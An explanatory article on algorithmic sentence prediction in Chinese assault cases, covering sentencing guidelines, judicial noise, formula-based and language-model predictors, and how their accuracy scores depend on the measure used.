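# Predicting criminal sentences by algorithm, and the limit that judges' inconsistency puts on accuracy

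## How a sentence is decided, and what noise means

Sentencing is the stage of a criminal case at which a court sets the punishment of a person it has convicted. When the punishment is prison, the court must choose a term in months. Researchers have built computer models, called sentence predictors, that take the facts of a case and predict the prison term a court is likely to impose. Risk-assessment tools, such as the American program COMPAS, instead estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court.

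Sentences are hard to predict because two judges may read the same file and give different lawful sentences, and a model that outputs a single number cannot match both. How much the sentences differ depends partly on how much discretion the law gives judges.

### From the statutory range to the announced sentence

Legislatures usually set a minimum and maximum term for a crime, called the statutory range, and let the court choose a sentence within it. In China, ordinary robbery carries three to ten years. *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (Jin, Zheng and Guo, 2025) uses two ranges for intentional injury, roughly the Chinese equivalent of assault: 6 to 36 months when the victim's injury is classed as "minor" and 36 to 120 months when it is classed as "serious".

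Some ranges are far wider. In 2006 Xu Ting took more than 170,000 yuan (about 25,000 US dollars) from a malfunctioning cash machine in Guangdong. The trial court sentenced him to life imprisonment, which was within the range for stealing from a financial institution. After a public outcry, his sentence was reduced to five years in 2008. In *Structuring Judicial Discretion in China*, Roberts and Pei (2016) use the case to illustrate two defects of Chinese sentencing at the time: the ranges were very broad, and judges had no common method for choosing a point inside them.

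China's Supreme People's Court responded with guidelines, which from 2014 covered 15 common offences nationwide. A newer version, issued jointly with the national prosecution service, took effect on 1 July 2021 and covers 23 offences, including intentional injury, as Luo (2021) reported for the news agency Xinhua. The guidelines set out a three-step method.

1. The judge picks a **starting point** within the statutory range, on the basis of the facts that make the act a crime at all.
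2. The judge adds time for facts that make the offence graver, such as further victims, and so reaches the **baseline sentence**. One province's 2014 rules added three to six months for each extra victim with a minor injury and one to two years for each with a serious one.
3. The judge adjusts the baseline, mostly by percentages, to reach the **announced sentence**. In the 2014 text voluntary surrender can take off up to 40%, an honest confession up to 20% and a guilty plea in court up to 10%, while a repeat offence adds 10 to 40%.

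The judge may also adjust the calculated sentence by up to 20% in light of the case as a whole. If the result is above the statutory maximum, the maximum applies. If it is below the minimum, the court normally imposes the minimum, though some legal grounds permit a lower sentence.

An invented case shows how much freedom judges still have. A man seriously injures one person in a fight and leaves another with a minor injury. The judge chooses a starting point of 54 months and adds 6 for the second victim, which makes a baseline of 60. The judge may cut this by up to 40% because the man gave himself up, and by up to another 40% because he compensated both victims and they forgave him. A judge who grants 10% for each, adding the percentages together, reaches 48 months, while one who grants 20% for each reaches 36, the bottom of the range. Both have followed the rules, and each can still apply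 the 20% margin, which for the first judge spans more than a year and a half.

Researchers who build predictors account for this discretion in their measurements. *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms* (2025) sets the judge's ordinary discretion at 20% of the sentence or two months, whichever is larger. The 20% comes from the guidelines and the two months from interviews with judges.

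Wang (2020), in *Empirical Test on the Standardization Level of Sentencing*, analysed 303,256 intentional-injury judgments and found that Chinese judges largely follow the three steps, with starting points and baselines that agree closely with the rules. But Roberts and Pei point out that a typical verdict lists the aggravating and mitigating facts without the weight each one received, and gives neither the starting point nor the baseline. In one appeal in Beijing, the court cut a three-year sentence to two years and nine months for voluntary surrender, without explaining why it chose so small a reduction when the guidelines allow up to 40%. Anyone who wants to predict sentences from published judgments therefore has to infer how the court got from the facts to the final sentence.

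The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) sets out two steps for sentencing in federal courts. The judge first calculates a guideline range from the seriousness of the offence, on a scale of 43 levels, and the defendant's criminal record, in six categories. For an offence at level 22, the range is 41 to 51 months for someone with little or no record and 84 to 105 months for someone in the highest category. The judge then weighs the purposes and factors that Congress has listed, including the need to avoid unwarranted disparities between similar defendants, and may sentence above or below the range. The ranges were mandatory until 2005, when the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that the mandatory scheme violated the right to trial by jury, and made the guidelines advisory.

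### Bias and noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the law professor Cass Sunstein named the scatter in such decisions "noise" in their book *Noise* (2021). Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. It differs from bias, which is an average error in one direction. On a shooting range, shots that cluster tightly to the left of the bullseye are biased, and shots that land all around it are noisy.

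Suppose 48 months is the right sentence for the man in the invented case, and five judges sentence him without consulting one another.

| Judge | Sentence (months) | Error (sentence minus 48) | Error squared | Distance from the judges' average (51) | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | −6 | 36 | −9 | 81 |
| B | 48 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 9 |
| C | 51 | +3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 54 | +6 | 36 | +3 | 9 |
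| E | 60 | +12 | 144 | +9 | 81 |
| **Average** | **51** | **+3** | **45** | **0** | **36** |

The bias is the average error, 3 months. The noise is the standard deviation of the sentences, which is the square root of 36, or 6 months. The mean squared error, 45, is exactly the sum of their squares, 9 and 36:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The identity holds for any set of judgments. Each judge's error is the difference between the judge's sentence and the group's average, plus the difference between that average and the right sentence. The square of this sum is the square of each part plus twice their product. The second part is the same for every judge and the first averages zero, so the product also averages zero, and only the two squares remain in the average squared error.

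In the example, most of the error is noise. If every judge became three months more lenient, the bias would disappear, but the mean squared error would fall only from 45 to 36. If all five judges instead agreed on 51 months, the error would fall to 9, but the defendant and everyone like him would still serve three months too many. Wang raises a similar concern about Chinese practice, that where the rules themselves may be wrong, highly standardised sentencing can repeat the mistake in case after case.

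Bias is hard to establish in sentencing because nobody agrees on the correct sentence, which the example assumed to be 48 months. Noise can be measured without knowing it, since the five sentences have a standard deviation of six months whatever the correct sentence is. Kahneman and his co-authors can therefore recommend a noise audit, in which many professionals independently judge the same cases, even in fields where there is no agreed correct answer. In one audit at an insurance company, the premiums that underwriters set for the same invented customers typically differed by 55%, about five times what the company's staff had expected. Similar studies of judges have found wide disagreement.

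The word "unwanted" in the definition matters more in law than in insurance. China's guidelines call for similar sentences in cases that are comparable in "facts, region and timing", and provincial courts write their own detailed figures to suit local conditions, so a gap between two provinces may be policy. Some people would also defend part of the gap between two judges in one courthouse, because discretion lets judges respond to what the rules left out. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein do not ask for zero noise either, since the rules that would achieve it can leave too little flexibility.

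They divide noise by source. Level noise is the difference between judges in average severity. Judge E, for example, may give everyone long sentences. Pattern noise is the difference between judges in which cases they treat more or less severely. Judges C and D might be equally strict on average, while C is harder on repeat offenders and D is harder on people who attack strangers. Occasion noise is variation in one judge's decisions on the same case at different times, perhaps because of mood or fatigue. A single case with one decision from each judge, like the one in the table, is not enough to separate the three. Level noise can be measured only when the same judges sentence many cases, and occasion noise only when a judge sentences the same case twice.

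The authors think that pattern noise is usually larger than level noise and that occasion noise is often a small share of the total, but they present this as tentative and note clear exceptions. They describe the defendant as facing two lotteries, one that assigns the judge and another that determines what sort of day the judge is having.

### What a perfect predictor would still get wrong

An algorithm that predicts sentences is scored against the sentence the court imposes, whether or not that sentence is right. Suppose a model receives the facts of the case in the example but not the name of the judge, and each of the five judges is equally likely to hear it. If the model predicts 51 months, the judges' average, its mean squared error is 36, the lowest that any single prediction can achieve. If it predicts 55, the error is 52, which is the same 36 plus the square of the four-month distance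 from the average. Predicting 48, the sentence assumed to be right, gives an error of 45. The judges are on average three months too harsh, so the most accurate prediction of their decisions is also three months too harsh.

The 36 is the irreducible error, which remains even when the model is perfect because outcomes vary among cases with the same recorded facts. Statisticians usually write an outcome as the average for such cases plus a random remainder. Better data and better algorithms can bring a model's output closer to that average, but they don't reduce the remainder. Jin and colleagues include such a random term in their formula for criminal sentences in China, and they prove that no predictor can reach perfect accuracy if the term's variance never falls below some positive amount.

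How much error is irreducible depends on the model's inputs. If the predictor in the example also had the judge's name and enough of that judge's past sentences, it could predict 60 for judge E and 42 for judge A. Level noise, and in principle pattern noise, would then be predictable, and most of the remaining error would be occasion noise.

Missing facts, by contrast, can make consistent judges look inconsistent. If every judge gives the same reduction when the victim threw the first punch, but the data do not record who threw it, the sentences will look scattered to anyone who has only the data. The residual, which is the difference between an actual sentence and a model's prediction, can therefore contain real disagreement between judges, unrecorded facts and shortcomings of the model, and its size alone does not show how much each contributes.

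Disagreement among judges limits how accurately an algorithm can predict their sentences. Jin and colleagues calculated this limit for intentional-injury cases in China and found that it is lower for minor injuries than for serious ones.

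## How a model turns a case file into a number of months

The invented man from earlier injured two people in a fight, gave himself up and won his victims' forgiveness by compensating them. In this version, he was also 17 at the time. A sentence predictor has to turn his case file, which is several pages of prose, into a number of months. Chinese researchers have built several kinds of model that do this. The easiest to follow is a formula that copies the steps of the sentencing guidelines.

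### From the judgment to a row of numbers

Jin and colleagues started from 4,305 intentional-injury judgments on China Judgments Online, the official website where Chinese courts publish their decisions. They reduced each judgment to 82 features, which legal professionals had reviewed for relevance to sentencing. Most are yes-or-no entries, such as whether the defendant surrendered voluntarily, recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

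Different parts of a judgment supply different features. The grade of the injury comes from the description of the facts. The circumstances of the case come from the facts, the court's reasoning and the list of laws it applied. For example, if the court applied Article 67, paragraph 1 of the Criminal Law, which governs voluntary surrender, the program can infer that the defendant surrendered voluntarily. The last part of the judgment contains the sentence, which is the number the model learns to predict.

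Regular expressions, which are fixed search patterns, extract text with a standard form, such as dates and legal clauses. A language model handles passages whose meaning depends on context, such as how badly the victim was hurt. A program that only searched for the phrase "self-defence" would wrongly record it whenever a court mentioned a claim of self-defence that it rejected. Legal experts checked a sample by hand and found about 98% of the extracted features correct. If that rate holds for all 82 entries, an average judgment still contains one or two mistakes.

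Some features overlap, and a careless count would reduce a sentence twice for the same conduct. Chinese law distinguishes four ways of cooperating:

- **Voluntary surrender** means turning oneself in and confessing truthfully.
- **Confession** means telling the truth without meeting the conditions for surrender.
- **Plea of guilt and acceptance of punishment** means admitting the charge and signing an agreement to the prosecutor's recommended sentence.
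- **Voluntary plea in court** means admitting guilt at the trial.

Jin and colleagues record a plea in court only when the other three are absent, as legal practitioners advised. The man in the example therefore gets 1 for surrender and 0 for confession and plea in court, even if he admitted everything at trial.

According to *Logic-Guided Multistage Inference for Explainable Multidefendant Judgment Prediction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), prosecutors draft the parts of a judgment that describe the defendant, the facts and the evidence. The judge writes the reasoning, which covers circumstances such as surrender and confession, and then the sentence. A model that takes its features from the judge's reasoning is therefore given the claims the judge accepted, whereas a defence lawyer forecasting a sentence before trial knows only that the client claims to have surrendered. Using information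 that would not exist before the judge decides is called leakage, and it can make a predictor look more useful than it would be in a live case.

### The formula, term by term

Jin and colleagues combine the features in a single formula:

sentence = clip [ (a + additions for victims) × (1 + p₁z₁) × (1 + p₂z₂) × … × (1 + q₁v₁ + q₂v₂ + … + η) + ε ]

Each z and v is a feature from the judgment, usually 0 or 1. Each p and q is a weight, the proportion by which that feature raises or lowers the sentence. The model learns these weights from past cases. The table applies invented weights to the example.

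| Term | Meaning | In the example | Running total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Starting point | 54 | 54 |
| Additions for victims | Extra months per victim, with separate weights for slight, minor, serious and fatal injuries | +6 for one minor injury | 60 |
| (1 + pz) | One bracket for each factor that the guidelines put first, such as youth or being an accomplice | Under 18: × 0.80 | 48 |
| (1 + q₁v₁ + … + η) | One bracket for all other factors, plus a constant, η, for whatever the formula leaves out | Surrender −0.15, compensation −0.05, forgiveness −0.05, η +0.05: × 0.80 | 38.4 |
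| ε | Noise | Unknown in advance, so the prediction omits it | 38.4 |
| Clip | Moves a total outside the statutory range to the nearest end | Already between 36 and 120 | 38.4 |

The model predicts 38.4 months.

The order of the brackets affects the result. An earlier model that Guo helped design added all the percentages together, which in the example would reduce the 60-month baseline by 40%, to 36 months. Jin and colleagues apply the 20% reduction for youth first, as the guidelines require, so the remaining percentages apply to 48 months rather than 60.

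A judge who objects to a single line of this table, such as one who thinks surrender deserves a 25% reduction instead of 15%, can change that weight and see the total fall to 33.6 months, which clipping raises to 36. The clipping is also open to objection here, because Chinese law lets courts go below the statutory minimum for offenders under 18, but the formula cannot produce a sentence under 36 months for a serious injury, however many reductions apply.

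### Learning from each new judgment

Courts keep publishing new judgments, and sentencing practice shifts as guidelines and judges' interpretations of them change. A model fitted once to an old collection becomes outdated, and refitting it to every judgment takes longer as the collection grows. Jin and colleagues instead take the judgments in date order and adjust the model's weights after each one, using only the current weights, the previous adjustment and the new case.

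The first step is to multiply out the brackets. With two factors, (1 + p)(1 + q) becomes 1 + p + q + pq, and each term gets its own weight. The formula inside the clipping function is then a weighted sum, which is much easier to correct after each case than a product.

1. The program calculates the average sentence it would expect from the current weights, allowing for noise and clipping. In the example this is about 41 months, not 38.4, because noise can push a sentence well above 38.4 but cannot push it below 36. (The figure uses the noise level that Jin and colleagues set for serious injuries.)
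2. It subtracts this from the sentence the court imposed. If the court gave 48 months, the difference is 7.
3. It raises the weights of the features present in the case in proportion to that difference. Features that are absent have a value of 0, so their weights do not move at this step.
4. It adds a fraction of the previous case's adjustment, called momentum, which smooths the path of the weights, and brings any weight that has left a preset range back inside it.

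The correction shrinks when the calculated total is near or beyond either end of the legal range. A sentence of 36 months may come from a total of 36 or from a total of 25 that the law raised to the minimum, so it carries less information about the weights than a sentence in the middle of the range.

A number called the step size sets how much the model changes after each case. With no momentum, the 7-month difference would raise the total for an identical defendant by about 4 months at a step size of 1, and by less than half a month at 0.1. A larger step lets the model adapt faster to changes in the law, but it also makes predictions depend more on the severity of the judge who decided the last case, whereas a small step averages over many judges.

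Jin and colleagues prove a minimum long-run accuracy for this procedure, which falls as the noise grows or as the weights drift faster. The proof requires drift to be slow only on average over long stretches of cases, so it allows an occasional abrupt reform. The formula for this minimum contains an unspecified constant, so it does not give a percentage. The proof also assumes a step size of at most 1, so it does not cover their serious-injury experiment, for which they list a step size of 10.

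### A neural network in place of the constant

The constant η adds the same 5% for every defendant. In the example, that is 5% of 48 months, or 2.4 months. In *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms*, published six months later, Dai, Zheng, Wang and Guo replace the constant with a small neural network, a flexible function with many internal weights learned in training. The network takes in facts about the case that the law does not explicitly list as sentencing factors and produces one number per case. An output of +0.15 for the man in the example would raise his predicted sentence from 38.4 to 43.2 months.

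The rest of the formula is almost unchanged, but the dataset is much larger, with 87,588 minor-injury judgments and 9,228 serious-injury judgments from 2019 to 2024. Dai and colleagues use 13 priority factors, including youth, old age, excessive self-defence, attempted crime and coerced participation. Another 22 factors include surrender, compensation, previous convictions and fault by the victim.

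The original formula has 38 numbers to learn, including the two weights for victims and the constant. Multiplying out the brackets raises that to 565,248, because every combination of the 13 priority factors gets its own entry. At that size, faster-learning methods need too much memory and computing time, so Dai and colleagues train the model in two stages.

In the first stage, they keep the constant and correct the long list of weights one case at a time, much as Jin and colleagues do. They then recover the 38 meaningful numbers from a few entries in the list. For example, the weight for youth is the entry for youth alone divided by the entry for the basic case.

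The second stage adds the neural network and adjusts its weights and the 38 numbers together, in 30 passes through the data, using Adam, a standard method for training neural networks. The first stage gives Adam a sensible starting point, which reduces the risk of ending at a poor solution.

The training also penalises the network when its average output strays from the constant found in the first stage, to keep that output a correction to the legal formula. But this average covers a batch of 245 cases, so a large increase for one defendant can cancel a large decrease for another, and the penalty does little to limit how far the network changes any one defendant's predicted sentence.

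The hybrid also handles changes in the law differently. Its first stage makes smaller corrections as cases accumulate, which makes sense if the correct weights don't change over time. After the second stage, the weights are fixed until someone retrains the model. Yet the judgments date from both before and after July 2021, when the new national guidelines took effect.

A judge could still read most of the calculation line by line, but the network's contribution would appear as a single adjustment, say 7.2 months on a baseline of 48, with no reason given. The readable weights also depend on an assumed starting point. Judgments rarely give the real one, so Dai and colleagues used the lower end of the range that the guidelines allow, which had worked best in earlier comparisons. If judges usually start higher, the other weights have to make up the difference, so a learned weight of −0.15 for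 surrender does not prove that judges take off 15%.

One of the 22 factors is probation, meaning that the court suspended the prison term. The judge decides this along with the sentence, so including it is a clear case of leakage. Chinese courts may suspend only terms of three years or less, and the model's range for serious injuries begins at three years. In a serious-injury case, a 1 for probation therefore leaves 36 months as the only possible prediction.

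### Language models that read the facts

Both formulas depend on a list of features drawn up in advance, and some of those features are themselves legal conclusions. For example, when several people attack someone, the court must decide who was a principal and who was an accomplice, but the description of the facts often treats the group as a whole. Zhang and colleagues built a model for such assaults around a text encoder, a type of language model that converts text into numbers instead of writing prose.

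For each defendant, the researchers' program makes a copy of the case description in which a placeholder replaces that person's name. The model infers the person's role from the facts, then passes this role to a second stage that predicts the prison term. The second stage also reads the court's reasoning, from which the researchers have deleted any sentence that mentions the roles. A judge can check the inferred role and reject it, but cannot see how the encoder gets from the text to the number of months.

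**Statutes as logic.** In *Bridging Legal Expertise and LLMs*, by Shen, Liu and colleagues, legal experts turn the law on causing a traffic accident into a diagram of 19 facts joined by AND and OR. For example, a driver commits the basic offence if the driver bears full or primary responsibility AND either one person died OR at least three were seriously injured. The language model only identifies which of the 19 facts appear in the case description. An ordinary program then follows the diagram to one of three sentencing ranges: under three years, three to seven, or more than seven.

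The design guards against a language model's errors about the law. When Shen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the text of the traffic-accident provision, it left out the heaviest sentencing range. With the diagram, a judge can trace every step and see whether a wrong result comes from a misread fact or a misdrawn rule. However, experts must draw a new diagram for each offence, and the output is only a range.

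Shen and colleagues defend that restriction by arguing that predicting to the month does not fit how judges work, since judges choose a range before they settle on a term. But under the guidelines the paper cites, judges then set a baseline and an exact sentence, so the argument supports predicting in stages better than it supports stopping at the range. In an assault case, where the grade of injury largely fixes the range, a judge would learn little from a predicted range.

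**Searching for rules and precedents.** In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that can search 51,784 statutes, about 1,200 legal books, more than 10 million criminal judgments and 200 sets of provincial and municipal sentencing guidelines while it works. To look up a rule, the model writes a query and names the source, and the program inserts the top three results into the model's working text.

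In one case, a man in Hunan province took a 50,000-yuan deposit for timber he falsely claimed to own. The model retrieved the fraud statute, which allows up to three years for a "large" amount and three to ten for a "huge" one, but sets no threshold in yuan. It then searched the Hunan guidelines, which treat 50,000 yuan as huge. A third search showed that compensating the victim and obtaining their forgiveness can reduce a sentence by up to 40%. The model chose the three-year minimum for a huge amount, the same sentence the court had imposed.

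A judge could open and check each of these sources, which isn't possible with either assault formula. But the model didn't give a starting point or a percentage for each reduction. It went straight from a list of mitigating facts to the minimum, so less of its arithmetic is visible than in the table above.

Chen and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Eighty percent of the score depends on whether the predicted term falls in the right one of ten bands, such as one to two years. A prediction of 23 months for a 13-month sentence therefore gets all of that 80%, but one just across a band boundary gets none of it. The other 20% comes from a second language model, which rates whether the case facts support the sentencing factors the first model listed.

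**Rewarding closeness to the real sentence.** Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, use a smoother reward. If S is the court's sentence and Ŝ the prediction, the reward for the sentence is

exp(−3 × |Ŝ − S| / S)

An exact prediction scores 1. When the court gave 12 months, a prediction of 10 scores 0.61 and a prediction of 18 scores 0.22. The score depends on the error as a fraction of the real sentence, so a prediction two months off a 60-month sentence scores 0.90.

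Before reinforcement learning, Kang and colleagues teach the model to write its reasoning in four steps: the key facts, the statute, the charge and the sentence. Judgments do not come with explanations in this form, so a larger language model writes them for 239,515 training cases. Reinforcement learning then uses another 9,691 cases, and the reward also depends on the statute and charge the model chooses, whether it includes all four steps and whether the steps are consistent with each other.

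One of the consistency checks compares the predicted sentence with a bell curve of past sentences for the same charge. It has only about a sixteenth of the total weight, but it scores predictions highest when they match the average sentence for the charge, whatever the facts of the case. Intentional injury has a single curve for both minor and serious injuries, so the check pulls predictions for unusually grave or trivial assaults towards the average.

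Of these designs, this one produces the explanation that looks most like a judge's, which makes it harder to assess. The larger model is given the verdict before it writes its explanation, so the smaller model might learn to justify sentences instead of working them out. Kang and colleagues found that the larger model reasoned backwards from the answer in early experiments, and then required it to reason forwards from the facts.

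To test the result, legal collaborators changed one decisive fact, such as the grade of injury, in each of 500 cases. The trained model changed its statute, charge or sentence in the legally expected direction 83% of the time, compared with 60% for a version trained on the unconstrained explanations. This shows most directly that the prediction responds to the facts. Kang and colleagues take it as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction, but the prediction could respond to the facts even if the written reasoning played no part.

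One of their published examples shows why the difference matters to a judge. A man pushed a neighbour during an argument over drainage pipes and broke the neighbour's leg, which the law classes as a minor injury. The court gave him 12 months. The model set a baseline of about a year, then cut it to 10 months for voluntary surrender, which the facts printed with the case don't mention. Without that reduction, the model's prediction would have roughly matched the court's sentence.

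## How accuracy is scored, and what predictors have reached

Researchers have published scores for sentence predictors using at least seven different measures. The same predictions can score above 90% on one measure and below 50% on another, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows which measure it comes from.

Three invented cases show how far the measures diverge. Each prediction misses by six months.

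| Case | Court's sentence (months) | Prediction (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Punch | 6 | 12 |
| Bar fight | 12 | 6 |
| Knife attack | 60 | 54 |

### Seven scores for the same three predictions

In the formulas, S is the court's sentence in months and Ŝ is the prediction.

The **mean absolute error** is the average of |Ŝ − S|, which here is 6 months. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the damages that the European Court of Human Rights awards, uses it as the main measure, in euros instead of months, because it is the easiest to interpret. But it counts a six-month error the same for the punch, where the error doubles the sentence, as for the knife attack, where it changes the sentence by only a tenth.

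**R squared** compares the model with someone who guesses the average sentence every time:

R² = 1 − [sum of (S − Ŝ)²] / [sum of (S − average S)²]

R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average, and below 0 for a worse one. The average sentence here is 26 months. The model's squared errors add up to 108, and those from guessing the average add up to 1,752, so R² is 0.94. The score is this high largely because the sentence for the knife attack is so long. Without that case, the same predictions for the other two would score −3.

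**Relative accuracy (RA)**, the measure that Jin and colleagues use, takes each error as a fraction of the actual sentence:

RA = 1 − average of |Ŝ − S| / S

The errors are 100%, 50% and 10%. They average 53.3%, so RA is 46.7%.

Dai and colleagues use **RA with discretion**, which has the same formula except that an error counts as zero if it is no larger than 20% of the sentence or two months, whichever is greater. For the knife attack this margin is 12 months, so the six-month error counts as zero and the overall score rises to 50%. An error outside the margin counts in full. If the court gave 60 months, a prediction of 48 counts as no error and a prediction of 47 counts as a 21.7% error.

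**Band accuracy** is the share of predictions that fall in the same band as the court's sentence. If the bands end at 6 months, 1 year, 2 years, 3 years and 5 years, only one of the three predictions, the one for the knife attack, falls in the right band, so the score is 33.3%.

The **CAIL2018 score** comes from a competition in predicting judgments held in China in 2018. It starts from the gap between two natural logarithms:

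v = |ln(Ŝ + 1) − ln(S + 1)|

A prediction earns 1 point if v is at most 0.2, 0.8 if it is at most 0.4, 0.6 if it is at most 0.6, 0.4 if it is at most 0.8, 0.2 if it is at most 1, and nothing if it is above 1. For a 12-month sentence, predictions from 10 to 14 months earn the full point. Swapping the prediction and the sentence leaves v unchanged, so the predictions for the punch and the bar fight both earn 0.4.

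**Normalised log-distance** is the score for sentences in LawBench, a set of Chinese legal tasks published in 2024 for testing language models. It uses the same v:

score = 1 − (average of v) / ln 216

The logarithm of 216 is about 5.4, large compared with the v of almost any real prediction, so even predicting ten years for a six-month sentence scores 47%. An answer with no readable prison term scores zero, and the test excludes cases that ended in life imprisonment or a death sentence.

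| Measure | Punch | Bar fight | Knife attack | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| R squared | – | – | – | 0.94 |
| RA | 0% | 50% | 90% | 46.7% |
| RA with discretion | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Band accuracy | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| CAIL2018 | 40% | 40% | 100% | 60.0% |
| LawBench | 88.5% | 88.5% | 98.1% | 91.7% |

### Why low guesses do better on relative accuracy

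RA can penalize predictions that are too high more than predictions that are too low. Predicting 12 months for a 6-month sentence is a 100% error, while predicting 6 months for a 12-month sentence is a 50% error. The error can't exceed 100% when a prediction is too low, but it can be far larger when a prediction is too high. In the range for minor injuries, predicting 36 months when the court gave 6 is a 500% error.

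This affects which prediction is best when judges disagree. Suppose courts give 6 months to half of a group of identical defendants and 12 months to the other half. A model that predicts the average, 9 months, has an RA of 62.5%, while a model that predicts 6 months has an RA of 75%. Predicting 6 months remains the best choice until courts give 12 months more than twice as often as 6.

A model trained to minimise relative error will therefore tend to predict lower sentences, on average, than courts impose. Dai and colleagues train the second stage of their hybrid model, which joins the legal formula to a neural network, to minimise this error. They don't report whether the model's predictions are too low on average.

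### What a constant guess can score

A program that ignores the facts can also score well if many sentences are the same. In an invented set of ten sentences for serious injury, six are at the legal minimum of 36 months and the others are 40, 44, 48 and 60 months. A program that answers "36 months" every time has an RA of 90.7%, or 93.5% with discretion, and a mean absolute error of 4.8 months. Only its R squared is poor, at −0.40, which means that always guessing the average sentence would have done better.

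Real sentences for serious injury probably do bunch at 36 months, because reductions normally stop at the legal minimum and because 36 months is the only term in this range that a court can suspend.

Neither Jin and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues report the score they would get by guessing the same sentence for every case. This would be easy to calculate, and without it we can't tell how much of a 95% score comes from using information about the case.

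Damages for human-rights violations raise a similar problem, because many awards are zero. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* therefore scores the recognition of zero awards separately. Methods that look up similar past cases were relatively good at recognizing zeros but not good at predicting the size of the other awards. Sentencing researchers could likewise report one score for sentences at the legal minimum and another for the rest.

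A constant guess scores even higher on the LawBench measure. A program that answers "15 months" to every case scores at least 84% whenever the actual sentence is between 6 and 36 months.

### Scores on Chinese assault cases

Dai and colleagues trained on four-fifths of their judgments and tested on the rest, about 17,500 minor-injury cases and 1,850 serious-injury cases. All of these scores are RA with discretion.

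| Model | Minor injury | Serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| Legal formula alone | 80.69% | 90.59% |
| Neural network alone | 85.66% | 94.38% |
| Hybrid, random starting weights | 86.46% | 93.29% |
| Hybrid, starting weights from the formula | 86.66% | 95.25% |

The scores limit how many predictions could have fallen outside the margin for discretion. Only errors larger than 20% of the sentence count, and for serious injuries the counted errors average 4.75% over all the cases, so fewer than 24% of those predictions can have fallen outside the margin. For minor injuries, the same calculation allows up to two-thirds of the predictions to have done so.

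A six-month error is a smaller fraction of a longer sentence, and the margin allowed for error also grows, from two months for a 6-month sentence to more than seven for a 36-month one. The higher scores for serious injuries therefore don't show that the model is better at assessing those cases.

The hybrid beat the formula alone by 6.0 points on minor injuries and 4.7 on serious ones, but the neural network may not account for the whole gain, because the training also differed. The formula alone learned from one pass through the cases, correcting errors measured in months. The hybrid then made 30 more passes to reduce relative error, which is close to the measure used to compare them. Training the formula by itself in the same way would have shown how much the network added, but Dai and colleagues don't report that test.

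The lead over the neural network alone is only about one point, which is hard to trust given how the team chose its results. Dai and colleagues ran each model that needed random starting weights ten times and kept the best run. They describe a training set and a test set, but no third set for choosing between runs. If they chose by test score, every figure involving a neural network is somewhat higher than a court should expect on new cases. They also don't report how much the ten runs varied, so the 0.2 points that the formula's starting weights added for minor injuries could be luck. The 2-point gain for serious injuries is better evidence that good starting weights help.

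The table supports the view that the hybrid is little or no less accurate than a neural network that has no legal structure. This matters to a court that wants to see most of the calculation.

Jin and colleagues scored their formula on plain RA, without allowing for discretion. They compared it with six standard methods, including linear regression, a neural network and several that combine many decision trees. The formula beat the best of the six by 1.3 points for minor injuries and 3.98 points for serious ones.

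The comparison was fair in one important respect: the team tuned the standard methods for relative error, the measure it then used to judge them. But the test set is small. It is a fifth of the judgments, with only about 860 cases for both grades of injury together. The team repeated the experiment with five random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) but always used the same split between training and test cases. The error bars therefore leave out the chance that a different split would have favoured another method, and a lead of 1.3 points could depend on the split.

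The two teams' published figures are not a fair way to rank their models, because any set of predictions scores at least as high with the allowance for discretion as without it. A model whose predictions were all 15% too low would have an RA of 85% without the allowance and 100% with it. For the same reason, the hybrid's 86.66% for minor injuries does not contradict the 83.61% ceiling that Jin and colleagues calculated for plain RA on a different set of judgments.

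### Scores for language models, and an earlier result from New Zealand

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, tested general-purpose language models on LawBench and the newer *ChJGBench* (2026). ChJGBench comes from an overlapping group of researchers and draws on 3,462 real cases. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't cover the newest ones. The statute score is F1, which combines the share of the statutes a model names that are correct with the share of the correct statutes it names. ChJGBench scores prison terms with its own similarity measure.

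| Model | LawBench, prison term | LawBench, statute | ChJGBench, prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.891 | 0.831 | 0.740 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 0.885 | 0.844 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 0.883 | 0.721 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3-8B, retrained by Hu and colleagues | 0.854 | 0.848 | 0.766 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview (Google) | 0.822 | 0.779 | 0.786 |
| Llama-3.1-405B (Meta) | 0.807 | 0.306 | 0.602 |
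| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.775 | 0.818 | 0.751 |

The best LawBench score is 0.891 out of 1, which corresponds to an average v of about 0.59. A model would get that v by predicting 44 months for a 24-month sentence. Some of the missing score may come from answers with no readable prison term, in which case the readable predictions were closer than that on average.

A case printed by Hu and colleagues also shows that LawBench's formula can give a large error a high score. A man who sold petrol without a licence received eight months, suspended for a year, but DeepSeek-R1 predicted 18 months in prison. The relative error is 125%, yet the formula gives the prediction 0.86. Qwen3-8B, retrained on 2.7 million legal questions with worked reasoning and then with reinforcement learning, predicted six months, possibly suspended.

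Llama-3.1-405B scored 0.306 on naming the right statute but 0.807 on predicting the prison term. A model that often fails to identify the right statute should have trouble predicting the sentence, so a score around 0.8 can't be strong evidence of legal competence.

The ranking of models also changes with the benchmark. GPT-5.1 ranked third at predicting prison terms on LawBench but second to last on ChJGBench, while Gemini-3-Pro-Preview rose from sixth to first. The benchmarks use different cases and different scoring formulas, so the results don't show which of the two caused the change.

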